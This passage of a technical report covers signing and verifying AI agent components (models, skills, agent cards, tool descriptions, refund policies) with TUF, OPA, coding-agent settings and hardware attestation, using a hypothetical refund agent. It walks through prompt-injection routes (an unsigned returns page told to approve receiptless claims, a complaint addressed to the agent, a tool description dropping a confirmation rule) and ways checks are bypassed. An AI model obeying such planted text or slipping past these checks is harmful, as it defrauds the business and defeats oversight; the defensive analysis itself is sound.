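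Ralphbean's answer to deletion is a rule that the verifier enforces. The shop's server could refuse any model unless it has both an approval from the security team and a passing report from the quality team. Deleting the failed report then would not get the model accepted, because the server would still find no passing one.

The rule protects less well against bad results that arrive later. If the model passed in March and failed a new test in June, deleting the June line leaves the March pass in place, and the server can't require a warning it has no record of. The shop could accept only reports from the past month, which would limit how long an old pass stays useful.

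The project had not settled the design by mid-2026. In April its working group paused a related change, *Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures* (ralphbean, 2025), to wait for a general rule about what a signature may leave out. Maruseac later named two open problems with the file that stores one attestation per line. A line can be deleted, and some tools won't understand certain attestation types.

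### The refund skill in NVIDIA's pipeline

OMS treats a model as a folder of files, so the same library can sign a skill with hardly any changes. NVIDIA has done this for its own catalogue, which held 110 skills in mid-2026. The company describes the signing as a public experiment. NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* sets out an order of work, and the shop could follow it for the refund skill:

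1. The author writes the skill with a narrow purpose and adds a set of test tasks, here sample claims with the correct decisions.
2. An automated validation checks the format and licence and looks for personal data and unsafe characters. It includes a security scan by a tool called SkillSpector, which looks for dangerous code, access to passwords and hidden instructions. If the scan finds that `check_receipt.py` sends orders to an outside server, the author fixes it or records why it is acceptable.
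3. A second check compares the skill with those already in the catalogue, to avoid duplicates.
4. Agents attempt the test tasks in an isolated environment, with and without the skill. The difference in scores measures what the skill contributes. If the agent wrongly rejects more claims with the skill than without it, the skill isn't ready.
5. The author completes a skill card, a document that names the owner and licence and describes the intended use, the output and the known risks. Reviewers check the skill and its card, including whether the description matches what the scripts do.
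6. The publisher signs the folder and adds the detached signature as `skill.oms.sig`.
7. The shop's server verifies the signature before it installs the skill.

The signature covers everything in the folder except itself, including the skill card and test results. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* recommends a strict check, which fails if anyone has added a file since signing. An added file can do harm even if the signed instructions never mention it. Suppose `check_receipt.py` uses Python's standard `csv` module to read a list of orders. Python looks for modules in the script's own folder first, so if an intruder puts a file called `csv.py` there, the signed script will load the intruder's code.

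NVIDIA's own examples don't always follow this advice. The commands in its skills repository and its announcement include an option to ignore unsigned files. With that option, the added `csv.py` would pass verification.

| What happens to the refund skill | Strict check | Check that ignores unsigned files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An intruder edits a line in `SKILL.md` after signing | Fails | Fails |
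| An intruder deletes `returns.md` after signing | Fails | Fails |
| An intruder adds `csv.py` after signing | Fails | Passes |
| An insider edits `SKILL.md` after the scan but before signing | Passes | Passes |

The last row matters because NVIDIA presents the signature as a way to tell whether a skill is the one that people reviewed. The signature can show this only if nobody changed the folder between review and signing. One way to check is for the scanner to record the folder's root digest and for the signing system to refuse to sign any folder with a different digest.

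The scan also covers only a selected part of the skill. It leaves out the evaluation and artifact folders, which the signature covers. A malicious script in the evaluation folder could therefore get a valid NVIDIA signature without being scanned. NVIDIA doesn't claim that a signature makes a skill safe, and it tells users to read the card and the scan report as well.

### A trust anchor from the same place as the skills

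To check an NVIDIA skill, a user needs the company's root certificate as a trust anchor. NVIDIA instructs users to download it from the main branch of the `NVIDIA/skills` repository on GitHub. The same repository holds the skills, their signatures and the source text of the documentation.

An intruder who can write to the repository, perhaps with a maintainer's stolen login, can't sign as NVIDIA. But the intruder could alter a skill, create a new root certificate, sign the skill under it, and replace the certificate in the repository. A company following the instructions for the first time would then download the false certificate along with the altered skill, and the check would pass. The check would fail for a company that had already saved the genuine certificate.

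So the signature helps existing users, as well as anyone who gets a skill from a mirror or marketplace and the certificate from the real repository. It does not protect new users from an intruder in the repository itself.

NVIDIA's instructions for models have a similar weakness, because users download the public certificate from the same catalogue service that provides the models. The instructions recommend checking the verification tool's digest before installing it, but give no digest for the certificate. Signing can eliminate the risk of a malicious distributor only if the trust anchor reaches users by a route the distributor doesn't control, although the Coalition for Secure AI writes that signing "completely" eliminates that risk.

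The publisher can post the certificate's digest somewhere that different people administer. A second website isn't enough if the same repository feeds it. A harness vendor can also include the certificate in its own signed releases. With keyless signing, the user needs the signer's expected identity, which should also come from a separate source. IBM publishes the signing identity for its Granite models in its own documentation, so someone who broke into its account on Hugging Face, a public model hub, could replace the weights but not the identity IBM tells users to expect.

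For companies that run a private Sigstore service, securesign's *Model Transparency* describes downloading a root file once, after which an update system called TUF handles key changes. The first download still needs care, but an intruder who arrives later can't simply give existing users a new root. The shop's own skills don't depend on that download, since the head of security has already installed the shop's root key on the server.

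### Signed agent cards

If the refund agent deals with other companies' agents under the Agent2Agent protocol, each side learns what the other is from its agent card, which lists skills and contact details. Someone who alters the card can redirect traffic or advertise false abilities. Hinds, in *Building Trust in the AI Agent Economy*, introduced sigstore-a2a, an early-stage tool that signs a card through Sigstore during the build and ties it to the source repository, commit and workflow. Other agents can then check where a card came from before they respond to it.

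Red Hat built this tool into software that manages agents on a cluster of servers, where it works alongside a separate identity check on the running program. The signature shows which pipeline produced the card, and the identity check shows that the card matches the program serving it. An agent with an altered card can still pass the identity check, which verifies the program but not how the card was made.

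Red Hat's software puts the card into a standard layout before computing a digest, so two copies that differ only in spacing have the same digest. This avoids the failure that a stray space would cause with the refund policy.

Companies can begin in an audit mode, which logs failed checks but blocks nothing. Once they turn on enforcement, an agent card with a bad signature never becomes active. A card with no signature still does, because Red Hat wants older agents to keep working during the transition. An intruder who can replace the stored card can therefore easily bypass the check by leaving out the signature. A company could prevent this with a list of agents that must have signed cards.

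Even a valid card may describe abilities the agent doesn't have. Red Hat treats that as a separate problem, which neither the signature nor the identity check addresses.

### Tool descriptions that change between sessions

A tool description is harder to sign because the shop may never have it as a file. A remote tool server sends its descriptions when the agent connects, and it can send different ones the next time. For example, the payment provider's server might describe its refund tool as "Refunds an order. Ask a person to confirm amounts over 100 dollars." and later leave out the second sentence. The agent might then stop asking for confirmation, even though the shop's signed harness, skill and configuration had not changed.

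The simplest defence is to lock the description. When the finance team approves the tool, the harness saves a digest of its name, description and input format. It compares the digest at every connection and stops if it has changed. Bhardwaj describes MCPShield, which keeps a lock file of digests for tool server configurations. His own tool's lock file also records which versions are compatible and the result of the tool's analysis, though he has left signing for a later version. A lock requires nothing from the provider. But it stops the agent whenever the provider corrects a spelling mistake, and after a few interruptions the staff may approve changes without reading them.

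With signed descriptions, the harness could accept a genuine update automatically. The provider would put each description into a standard layout, as Red Hat does with agent cards, add a version number and sign it. The harness would check that the signer is the one it expects for that tool and refuse any version older than the last one it saw. This would stop someone who tampered with the text on its way to the agent, or who took over the server without getting the signing key. If the server holds the key and signs whatever it sends, an intruder on the server can sign as well. Signing also wouldn't stop the provider from writing a description that steers the model towards its more expensive tool.

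The shop could use both methods, accepting signed changes to the wording automatically but requiring approval when a change affects permissions, such as a new "read-only" label on a tool that moves money. Wording can change the agent's behaviour too, so the shop might prefer to lock everything for the refund tool.

Maruseac wants to extend OMS to agent cards and to instruction files such as `SKILL.md`. Tool descriptions that a server sends live would fit that plan only if the provider also published them as files.

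Signing a tool's description does not control what the tool does. Bhardwaj points out that a tool server declares the inputs and outputs of its tools but not the access they need, so a server that offers to search files may also run arbitrary commands. The payment provider can change its tool's program without changing the signed description.

### Signed instructions that point to an unsigned page

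The refund skill might contain this instruction: "For electronics, follow the rules on the manufacturer's returns page", followed by a web address. The signature covers the text of the address but not the contents of the page.

On the day of the scan, the page contains ordinary rules. A month later, somebody adds a line telling agents to approve claims without a receipt. The line could come from the manufacturer, an intruder, or a stranger who bought the address after it lapsed. The agent fetches the page while handling a claim and may follow the new line as if it were part of the skill. The strict check passes because no file in the folder has changed, and the transparency log has no new entry because nobody signed anything. NVIDIA lists fetching remote content among the things a skill can ask an agent to do, and researchers have tested skills that exploit this.

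The same gap appears wherever a signed file refers to something by name only. A signed script may install a library without specifying a version. Maruseac gives the example of Ollama and similar tools, which download the model named in a developer's script the first time the script runs. Even if the script is signed, whoever controls that name on the download service chooses the weights.

For the returns page, the shop's best option is to copy the rules into `references/returns.md` and sign the folder again. Every change to the rules then needs a new release, which is slower but means a reviewer sees the change. If a page shouldn't change at all, the skill can include its digest, and a script can check the page against it before the model reads the text. Information that has to be current, such as an exchange rate, is safer if a script fetches it and passes on only a number within a plausible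 range.

NVIDIA has reviewers check whether a skill declares its network access and needs it for its stated purpose. The shop can also have the harness block every address the card doesn't list. That would stop a script from contacting an unknown server, but the agent could still read the altered returns page, because the reviewers approved its address.

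## Delivering configuration and policy updates securely

If the shop copies outside rules into the signed skill folder, it has to issue new versions more often, and a new version only helps once the server receives it. A new refund policy also only helps once the server receives it. Suppose the finance team decides that fraud has become too expensive, cuts the refund cap from 200 dollars to 50, and signs the new policy as version 42. Version 41, with the old cap, still has a valid signature.

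An intruder who can answer the server's download requests, perhaps after breaking into the storage service that holds the policies, can exploit this without any key. If the server already has version 42, the intruder can send version 41 again, which is a rollback attack. If the server still has version 41, the intruder can keep repeating old answers so that the server never detects version 42. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) call this a freeze attack in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*. Either way, a fraudster can collect up to 150 dollars more per claim.

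If Finance revoked its key after every change, everything else the key has signed would become invalid, and the revocation would have to reach the server over the connection that the intruder controls.

### Four roles with different keys

The Update Framework (TUF) is a design for update systems that must stay safe even when an attacker controls the download service and has stolen some of the keys. Samuel and colleagues, who introduced it, examined 16 updaters and configurations, including Firefox's and those of several Linux distributions. Four gave clients no protected way to tell whether their information was current, and most of the others relied on the encrypted connection to the download server. None used signed files for this purpose. An encrypted connection doesn't help if an attacker controls the download server, and the key for that connection must be kept on an internet-facing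 machine.

TUF leaves the policy file as it is and signs small files that describe it. Four roles sign these files, each with its own keys:

| Role | What it signs | Who might hold the keys at the shop | How long the file might last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Root | The list of keys for every role, including its own | The head of security and several colleagues, offline | Two years |
| Targets | The names, sizes and digests of the files to install | The finance team, offline | Until the next planned policy change, about a month |
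| Snapshot (called "release" in 2010) | The current version number of every targets file | The release manager | About a month |
| Timestamp | The version number and digest of the current snapshot file | An automatic job | One day |

A key that signs every few hours has to stay on a networked machine, where it is easiest to steal, so TUF gives it the least power. The finance and root keys are rarely needed, so they can stay offline.

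The targets role can also delegate. It could let finance sign only files under `policy/` and engineering only files under `skills/`, so that a thief with the engineering key couldn't change the cap. Delegation creates several targets files, so an attacker might combine a new refund skill with an old policy. The snapshot file prevents this "mix-and-match" attack by listing the versions that belong together.

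### Version 41 arrives after version 42

TUF compares the version numbers of the signed files that describe the policy and never looks inside the policy itself. Suppose finance raises the version of its targets file with each new policy, so that targets version 42 contains the digest of the policy with the 50-dollar cap. The server has stored timestamp version 310, which points to snapshot version 90, which lists targets version 42. Following the specification from The Update Framework, slightly simplified, the server looks for an update like this:

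1. It notes the current time and uses it for every expiry check.
2. It fetches any newer root files and verifies them.
3. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signature. It rejects a version below 310, or one that points to a snapshot below version 90, and then checks the expiry date.
4. It downloads the snapshot file and compares its digest and version with the timestamp file. It checks the signature, rejects the file if any targets file has disappeared or gone down in version, and checks the expiry date.
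5. It downloads the targets file, compares its version with the snapshot, and checks the signatures and the expiry date.
6. It downloads the policy and compares its digest with the one in the targets file.

An intruder who replays the complete set of files from last month fails at step 3, because the old timestamp file has an older version number, such as 280. If the intruder sends the current timestamp file with the old snapshot, the digests don't match at step 4.

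Stealing the timestamp and snapshot keys isn't enough to restore the 200-dollar cap. With the timestamp key, the intruder can sign a timestamp version 311 that points to snapshot 89, but the server rejects it because it has already seen snapshot 90. With the snapshot key as well, the intruder can sign a snapshot version 91 that lists targets version 41, but the server rejects that too because it has already stored version 42. The intruder would also need finance's keys, or the root keys.

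These comparisons depend on the TUF files the server has saved. A cloud server that starts from a clean image has only the files in that image, so it would accept version 41 if the old files had not yet expired. The shop should keep the latest TUF files in storage that survives a restart, or put recent copies in the image. Saved files are useful even after they expire. VMware describes a test confirming that TUF's reference implementation still uses an expired timestamp file for the rollback comparison, even though it no longer trusts the file.

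The same problem arises when an agent installs a skill for the first time. Its user has never seen an earlier version, so there seems to be nothing to compare it with. Kuppusamy, Diaz and Cappos (2017) solve this in *Mercury* by having the client store the version numbers of every project in the registry, including those it hasn't installed. They calculated that with this method, each user of the Python registry would download about 3.5% of the size of an average package per month. The older approach, which fetched developers' signed files for every project, would have required downloading two to three times the size of a package.

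Programmers can also get the comparisons wrong. Cybersecurity Help lists a flaw in versions 0.1.0 to 0.2.0 of TUF's Go implementation, which checked for rollback incorrectly in every role except root. An attacker could use the flaw to force clients to install old versions.

The shop will sometimes want to restore the old cap. *Supply Chain Security for Tools and Prompts* (Kovi, 2026) recommends shipping an agent's prompts, tool definitions and rules as one signed release and being able to roll back to an earlier one. Under TUF, finance would roll back by signing the old text again as version 43. A switch that turned off the version check would be quicker, but an intruder could use it too.

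### When version 42 never arrives

Suppose the server still has version 41. The shop's automatic job signs a new timestamp file every six hours, and each one is valid for 24 hours. The job last ran at 6:00 on Monday, and finance signs version 42 at 10:00. An intruder blocks all newer files and keeps sending the 6:00 timestamp file.

The signature is genuine and the server already has that version number, so it detects no change. When the file expires at 6:00 on Tuesday, the server can report a possible freeze. By then, the intruder has kept the old cap in force for 20 hours after the change.

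A program that follows only the numbered steps in the specification's update workflow might accept the same timestamp file forever. Under those steps, a client that receives the same timestamp version again ends the update without an error, before the expiry check. A general rule elsewhere in the specification forbids clients to trust an expired file, so the server should also check the expiry date of the file it has stored. It needs a reliable clock as well, because an intruder who can set the clock back can make an expired file appear valid.

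Stolen keys can make a freeze last longer. Samuel and colleagues worked out what an attacker gains from each combination, assuming the attacker can also answer the client's requests:

| Keys stolen | Install a malicious policy | Keep updates hidden after the timestamp file would have expired | Mix old and new files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timestamp | No | Until the snapshot, targets or root file expires | No |
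| Timestamp and snapshot | No | Until the targets or root file expires | Yes |
| Targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | Until the root file expires | Yes |
| Root | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With the lifetimes in the shop's plan, a thief with only the timestamp key could hide version 42 for about a month. Shortening the snapshot's lifetime to a week would cut this to a week, but would require one more signature each week.

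The thief could also use the version check against the shop by signing a timestamp file with version 1,000,000. The server would then reject the genuine version 311 as a rollback. Kuppusamy and colleagues call this a fast-forward attack. To recover, the root role replaces the stolen key. When a new root file changes the timestamp or snapshot keys, the server deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files, so it no longer compares new files with version 1,000,000.

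To replace root keys, holders of both the old and new keys sign the new root file. If the old root file requires two signatures and the new one requires three, the new file needs at least two from the old keys and three from the new. A server that has been off for a year downloads every root file it missed, in order, and checks each against the one before. An intruder can still withhold the new root file from a server, which then trusts the old keys until the old file expires. A root file that lasts two years therefore means less work for the head of security, but it gives a thief more time to use a stolen key after the organization tries to revoke it.

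Some engineers doubt that the regular re-signing is worth it. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these heartbeats "by far the most controversial part of TUF" and says they address a narrow threat. For ordinary software, hiding an update helps an attacker only if the old version has an exploitable flaw. The refund cap is a better case for heartbeats, because anybody with a false claim profits from the old version immediately. But heartbeats can also cause failures without an attacker. If the automatic re-signing job breaks on a Friday evening, every server will have an expired file by Saturday night.

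### How many people should sign

TUF lets each role require several signatures. If finance has five keys and the server requires three signatures, a thief needs three keys. The server must count each key only once, or a thief with one key could submit its signature three times.

If an attacker has a probability p of stealing each key, and the thefts are independent, the chance of getting at least t of n keys is:

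```
P = sum over k from t to n of  C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k keys out of n. For three of five keys, each with a 5% chance of being stolen, the terms for exactly three, four and five stolen keys are 0.1128%, 0.0030% and 0.00003%, which add up to about 0.12%.

| Signatures the server requires | Chance that a thief can sign |
| --- | --- |
| One, from a single key | 5% |
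| Any one of five keys | 22.6% |
| Two of two | 0.25% |
| Two of three | 0.73% |
| Three of five | 0.12% |

Giving five people a key each considerably weakens security if any one of them can sign alone. Requiring both of two keys is fairly strong, and Samuel and colleagues suggest it as a minimum for small projects, but losing either key stops all signing until the root role appoints a new one. Requiring three of five keys still allows signing after two are lost. Samuel and colleagues recommend several signatures for the root and targets roles and a single key for the timestamp role, where a theft does less harm.

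The 5% is only an illustration. Samuel and colleagues write that this risk "cannot be clearly quantified", and the formula assumes that thefts are independent, which is usually too optimistic. If the five signers keep their keys in the same password manager, or on laptops that one administrator controls, a single break-in exposes all five. Suppose such a break-in has a 1% chance, and otherwise the thefts are independent. The total risk is then 1% plus 99% of 0.12%, or about 1.1%, almost ten times the figure from the formula. Adding a sixth and seventh signer would hardly change it, but moving three of the five keys to separate places would reduce it, because the break-in would then expose only two keys and the server requires three. A flaw in the software that generated the keys could also expose them together, so Samuel and colleagues suggest using different software for different keys.

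A thief can also collect keys over several years. If each key has a 5% chance of being stolen per year and nobody notices or replaces a stolen key, a thief has about an 8% chance of holding three of the five after five years. If the shop replaces all five keys every year, that chance falls to about 0.6%.

### Signed bundles in Open Policy Agent

Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source program that evaluates rules for other software, has a simpler update system than the one TUF describes. The harness could ask OPA whether to allow each refund, and OPA would download its rules from a server in a compressed folder called a "bundle". OPA's *Bundles* gives an example in which OPA checks for a new bundle every 10 to 20 seconds.

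Signing OPA bundles is optional. A signed bundle contains a `.signatures.json` file with a signed list of the other files and their digests. OPA checks the signature with a key that the administrator supplied separately, then requires the files in the bundle to match the list exactly, so adding a file makes the check fail. OPA puts JSON and YAML files into a standard layout before computing their digests, as Red Hat's software does with agent cards.

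If OPA is configured with a verification key, it rejects unsigned bundles. Without a key, it rejects signed bundles but activates unsigned ones without checking them. An intruder who can alter a bundle bound for a server without a key can therefore delete `.signatures.json` and rewrite the rules, and OPA will accept them.

Unlike TUF, OPA does not compare a new bundle's version with the last one it accepted. It also ignores the time of signing, which is included "for informational purposes only". A bundle can contain a revision label, but the documentation describes no expiry date and no rule that a new revision must be later than the old one. If an intruder with access to the bundle server replaced version 42 with the signed version 41, OPA would verify the signature, activate the bundle, and go back to the 200-dollar cap.

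Finance could partly fix this by putting an expiry date in the bundle's metadata, which is signed and available to OPA's rules, and writing a rule that refuses automatic refunds after that date. Both attacks would then work only until the bundle expires. To reject older versions outright, the shop could write its own verification plugin, which OPA supports, or have a TUF client fetch the bundles first.

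OPA currently accepts only one signature per bundle, so it can't enforce a threshold of signatures. A release system could collect three approvals before it signs, but an attacker with that system's key could sign a bundle without them. OPA's "delta" bundles, which change only data, such as the value of a cap, don't support signing. An organization that wants a signature on every change therefore has to send full bundles.

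If a bundle fails its check, or OPA can't reach the server, OPA keeps the rules it already has and reports the problem. An administrator can also have OPA save the latest bundle to disk so that it can start without the server. This keeps refunds running through an outage, but it also lets an intruder who blocks the connection keep version 41 in force indefinitely, unless somebody reads the reports.

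If the shop loads several bundles, each one declares which part of the rules it owns. OPA does not rank the bundles, and if two declare the same part, it can go into an error state.

### Administrator settings in coding agents

The shop's engineers use coding agents to maintain the harness, and the head of security wants a rule that no coding agent may read the payment credentials. The coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both let an administrator impose settings on every developer.

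For Claude Code, an administrator can enter settings in a web console, from which the program downloads them, or place them on each machine with a file or device-management software. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* and *Managed settings* describe no signature check for either route. Downloaded settings rely on the connection to Anthropic's server, and settings placed on the machine rely on the operating system, which can stop ordinary users from editing the file. That is close to what Samuel and colleagues found in most updaters in 2010. Anthropic calls the downloaded settings "a client-side control, not a security boundary" and recommends the second route when a company manages its machines.

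Administrators' settings override developers' own, though in some cases a developer's stricter value still applies. Claude Code ranks administrator sources with downloaded settings first, then device-management policies, then files. By default it uses the first source that contains any policy setting and ignores most of the others, even where they don't conflict.

Suppose each of the shop's machines has a file that blocks access to the payment credentials, and a colleague later uses the web console to set a default model. Claude Code would switch to the downloaded settings and drop the file's rule about credentials. It shows no warning, although its status command lists the sources it skipped. Some restrictions, such as the locks on network access, apply from any source. An administrator can merge all the sources, which is safer when the same people control them.

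According to OpenAI, Codex resolves conflicts between requirements one field at a time, and cloud requirements override those from macOS device management. *Codex CLI Enterprise Managed Configuration* (Vaughan, 2026) places a requirements file on the machine next in the order, and describes a separate file of defaults that developers may change during a session. A cloud setting for the default model would therefore leave the machine's rule about credentials in place. If a developer's own setting breaks a requirement, Codex switches to a permitted value and tells the developer.

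Codex does use a signature, but only to detect casual edits to the requirements it has downloaded and saved on the developer's machine. According to a public copy of its code history, *core-agent-ide/codex-rs/cloud-requirements* (2026), the program signs the saved copy with a key built into the program itself. It ignores the copy if the signature is invalid, the copy has expired, or it belongs to another user. A determined developer could extract the key or build a version of Codex without the check, but the engineers' note puts such a person outside their threat model. The signature also doesn't show that OpenAI's server or the shop's administrator issued the contents.

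### Stop, or run on the old policy

When an agent can't get a current policy, it can stop (fail closed) or carry on (fail open). TUF reports the error and leaves this choice to the application. Claude Code normally carries on, and an administrator can change this with a setting called `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh`:

| What fails in Claude Code | Default | With `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` |
| --- | --- | --- |
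| The download at startup, on a machine with a saved copy | Runs on the saved copy and warns the user in interactive sessions | Exits |
| The download at startup, on a machine without one | Runs without the downloaded settings and warns the user in interactive sessions | Exits |
| The hourly refresh during a session | Carries on | Carries on |

Anthropic can also require a company's settings to load before any session starts. A freeze is still possible in the last row, because an open session keeps its old rules for as long as somebody blocks the refresh. On a new machine, the head of security has to deliver the setting through device management or a file, because the program can't apply a setting it hasn't downloaded.

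Claude Code does not start if an administrator's policy file contains invalid JSON, but it does start if the file is missing. It also starts, without the file's rules, if the operating system denies it permission to read the file and no other administrator source supplies a policy. An installation script that sets the wrong file permissions could therefore turn off the rule about credentials on every machine.

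When OpenAI's engineers added cloud requirements to Codex on January 30, 2026, a failed download did not stop the program, and gt-oai (2026), in *Commit graph*, listed failing closed as work still to do. On February 27, alexsong-oai (2026), in *Commit graph*, recorded that change for the command-line tool only. Another change cut the saved copy's lifetime from an hour to 30 minutes and added a refresh every five minutes. The short lifetime works somewhat like TUF's timestamp file, since it limits how long an old copy can replace a fresh download.

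If an agent fails closed, an attacker who can block its connection can stop it. For a coding agent, this means some lost working hours. For the refund agent, failing closed could leave honest customers waiting for their money during an ordinary network fault, while failing open would let a fraudster keep the 200-dollar cap in place.

The shop can avoid both by deciding what the agent may do without a current policy. When the policy expires, the agent could keep reading claims and preparing refunds, while a person approves each payment. An intruder who blocked the update would then only slow refunds down. This rule has to be in the program that enforces the policy, because the shop can't rely on an expired policy file to contain it.

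## Checking that the running agent matches what was signed

A rule about what the refund agent may do without a current policy works only if the server is running the program that contains the rule. The checks described so far mostly examine a file when somebody downloads or installs it. The agent then runs for days and receives tools and text while it works.

### Between the check and the use

Suppose the server verifies the harness, the skill and the policy when it starts at 8:00 on Monday. At 9:00, an intruder with access to the disk edits `references/returns.md`, and the agent reads the edited file when the next claim comes in. At 10:00, the harness connects to a tool server that has since added a tool. At 11:00, a customer's complaint containing a sentence addressed to the agent enters the model's context. The 8:00 checks were correct, but they no longer cover everything the agent is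 working with.

Security engineers call the 9:00 problem a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. It can also occur in the agent's own work. For example, an agent might see that nobody has refunded an order, then refund it just after a colleague has done so. Lilienthal and Hong (2025) wrote 66 realistic tasks to study such flaws in *Mind the Gap*. They reduced the rate of flaws in the agents' runs from 12% to 8% by rewriting the prompt, monitoring the relevant data for changes, and fusing the check and the action into one tool. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a later study found the flaw in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change between an agent's plan and its click.

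Fusing the order lookup and the payment into one step in the payment tool suits the refund agent best, because a colleague then can't issue a refund between them. Signatures can't prevent this problem, because the change is to the order and not to a file.

### When to check

| When the shop checks | What it catches | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At installation | Files altered on the way to the server | Any later edit |
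| At deployment, whenever the server starts | Edits made since installation | The 9:00 edit |
| At each load | The 9:00 edit, and unapproved skills added during a session | The customer's sentence |
| Continuously, by watching the agent's actions | Actions outside the agent's task, whatever caused them | Harmful actions that look like normal work |

A check at each load has to cover the same bytes the model receives. If the harness computes a file's digest and then reads the file again, an intruder can swap the file in between. The harness should read the file into memory once, check that copy and pass it to the model.

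Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills*, built a loader that every skill must pass through to reach the model. The model chooses which skill to load but can't skip the loader's check. For a skill stored on the user's own device, the loader computes the digest at every load and compares it with the registry's record. The local check added at most 0.495 milliseconds. The registry lookup averaged 51.7 to 157.6 milliseconds, depending on the type of registry, which is still short compared with the time a model takes to respond.

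The loader also restricts permissions when a request loads several skills. Only the permissions that all of them declare apply automatically, and the user has to approve the rest. If the refund agent loaded a second skill for writing polite emails, which declares no payment tool, the user would have to approve every refund. This blocks attacks in which one skill exploits another's permissions, but it also requires approval for harmless combinations.

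*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a simulated system that checks even later, just before the model runs. It compares the model, the code of approved tools and a digest of the system prompt with the approved values. The design reasonably leaves the results unsigned, because no separate party produces them. The check runs in the same process as the agent, so an intruder who controls that process can switch off the check.

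*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes comparing the observed actions of an agent on a supercomputer with limits derived from its authorised job. In the shop, such a monitor could stop an agent that began reading supplier contracts after receiving a malicious complaint, even though all its files still matched the signed versions. It would have more trouble catching a false claim for 150 dollars.

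### Measurements made by hardware

An intruder who controls the server's operating system can make any software check on that server report success. Remote attestation avoids this by having the processor measure the software and another machine verify the result.

WhatsApp's Private Processing, which uses AI on Meta's servers for tasks such as summarising messages, is a well-documented example. Meta designed it so that even Meta can't read the messages, and a phone therefore has to decide whether to trust a server before it sends anything. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), last updated in October 2026, describes the process, which in simplified form is:

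1. When a virtual machine starts, its AMD processor computes a digest of the firmware, the core of the operating system, its start-up settings and a small initial file system.
2. The initial file system checks the digest of the main one. Software in the main file system then checks the service's programs, models and system prompts against signed entries in a log run by Cloudflare, an outside company.
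3. The phone sends a random number, and the virtual machine creates a new key pair for the connection.
4. A security processor inside the AMD chip signs a report. The report contains the measurement, the chip's firmware versions, and digests that cover the random number, the new public key and the log entries. The signing key is unique to the chip.
5. The phone traces the signature to AMD's root key, which is its trust anchor for the hardware. It also checks the random number, the public key, the firmware versions and Cloudflare's signatures, and rejects software that has expired or that Meta has revoked.

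The phone then encrypts the messages so that only the holder of the new private key can read them. The report includes the matching public key, so an intruder can't pass on a genuine report from a good machine and read the messages on another.

Old software also produces genuine reports, so the phone needs protection against rollback. Log entries expire after some weeks for the basic system image and after some months for models. Meta publishes a new revocation list every three hours, and each list is valid for 24 hours. An intruder who withheld newer lists could therefore keep a revoked version in use for up to a day, much like the freeze on the shop's policy server.

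The measurement protects only what it covers. Before launch, the security company Trail of Bits audited the system and found 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains several:

| What the auditors found | What an attacker could do | Meta's fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The machine loaded some settings after the measurement | Use a setting to load malicious code while the measurement stayed correct | Allow only safe characters and reject dangerous settings |
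| The measurement left out tables that describe the hardware | Define a fake device that can read the machine's memory | Verify the tables at start-up |
| The phone trusted the firmware's own report of its version | Run old, vulnerable firmware and report a new version | Read the version from AMD's signed certificate |
| Reports contained no random number | Break into one machine once and reuse its report indefinitely | Include the phone's random number |

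Meta resolved 16 of the issues before launch and partly addressed four more. It did not fix the other eight, which were all of low or informational severity, and gave a reason for each.

Even a complete measurement leaves gaps. Meta keeps its models and system prompts private and logs only their digests, so outsiders can see that a prompt changed but not how. It releases programs to eligible researchers, but Trail of Bits found that the system images were still difficult to rebuild exactly. Cloudflare's log is a simple list without the cryptographic structure a phone would need to confirm that an entry is public, so the phone relies on Cloudflare's honesty.

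The measurement also can't cover what happens after start-up. If an attacker later exploits a bug, the digest stays the same. The service can run up to five web searches for each user prompt, and its measurement is the same whichever pages they return. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) proposes adding digests of each run's input, policy and result to the report. For the refund agent, this would prove which complaint the model read, but not that the complaint was honest.

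The shop could use attestation to protect its payment credentials. A separate service would hold the credentials and release them only to a machine whose report matches the signed harness. The service needs a reference measurement to compare with the report. The head of security could compute one from the source code if the build gives the same result every time. Otherwise the build platform would have to compute and sign it.

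This still leaves the commercial model, which runs on the provider's machines. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes that the provider sign a record linking a signing key to the digest of the deployed weights and to hardware evidence. The provider would then use that key to sign each answer together with a digest of the request. Without the hardware evidence, the record would be only the provider's signed claim about which weights it runs. The proposal is an individual draft that expires on October 2, 2026. This kind of verification depends on the provider's cooperation. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use and finds none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

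### A certificate for the agent's tools

Attesting the harness doesn't settle the 10:00 problem, because an agent can gain a tool without any change to its program. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes a certificate that becomes useless when the agent's tools change. For the refund agent it might contain:

| Field | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| Identities | The agent's identifier and that of its issuer, the head of security |
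| Public key | The agent's own key |
| Model | Provider, name and version |
| Tools and skills | An identifier, version, digest and permissions for each |
| Limits | The most sensitive credentials it may use, how far it may delegate to other agents, the models allowed and a maximum rate of use |
| Reproducibility | Whether someone can re-run the model and expect the same answer |
| Dates and signature | Start, expiry and the issuer's signature |

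To summarise the tools, the issuer puts the entries into a standard layout and computes one digest:

```
D = SHA-256(layout of all entries (identifier, version, digest, permissions))
```

When the agent asks to use a credential, such as the payment key, the verifier checks the chain of certificates and recomputes the digest D from the agent's current tools and skills. If the result differs from the signed value, the verifier denies access. It also checks the limits and whether the issuer has revoked the certificate. The digest doesn't include conversations or memories, so ordinary work doesn't affect access.

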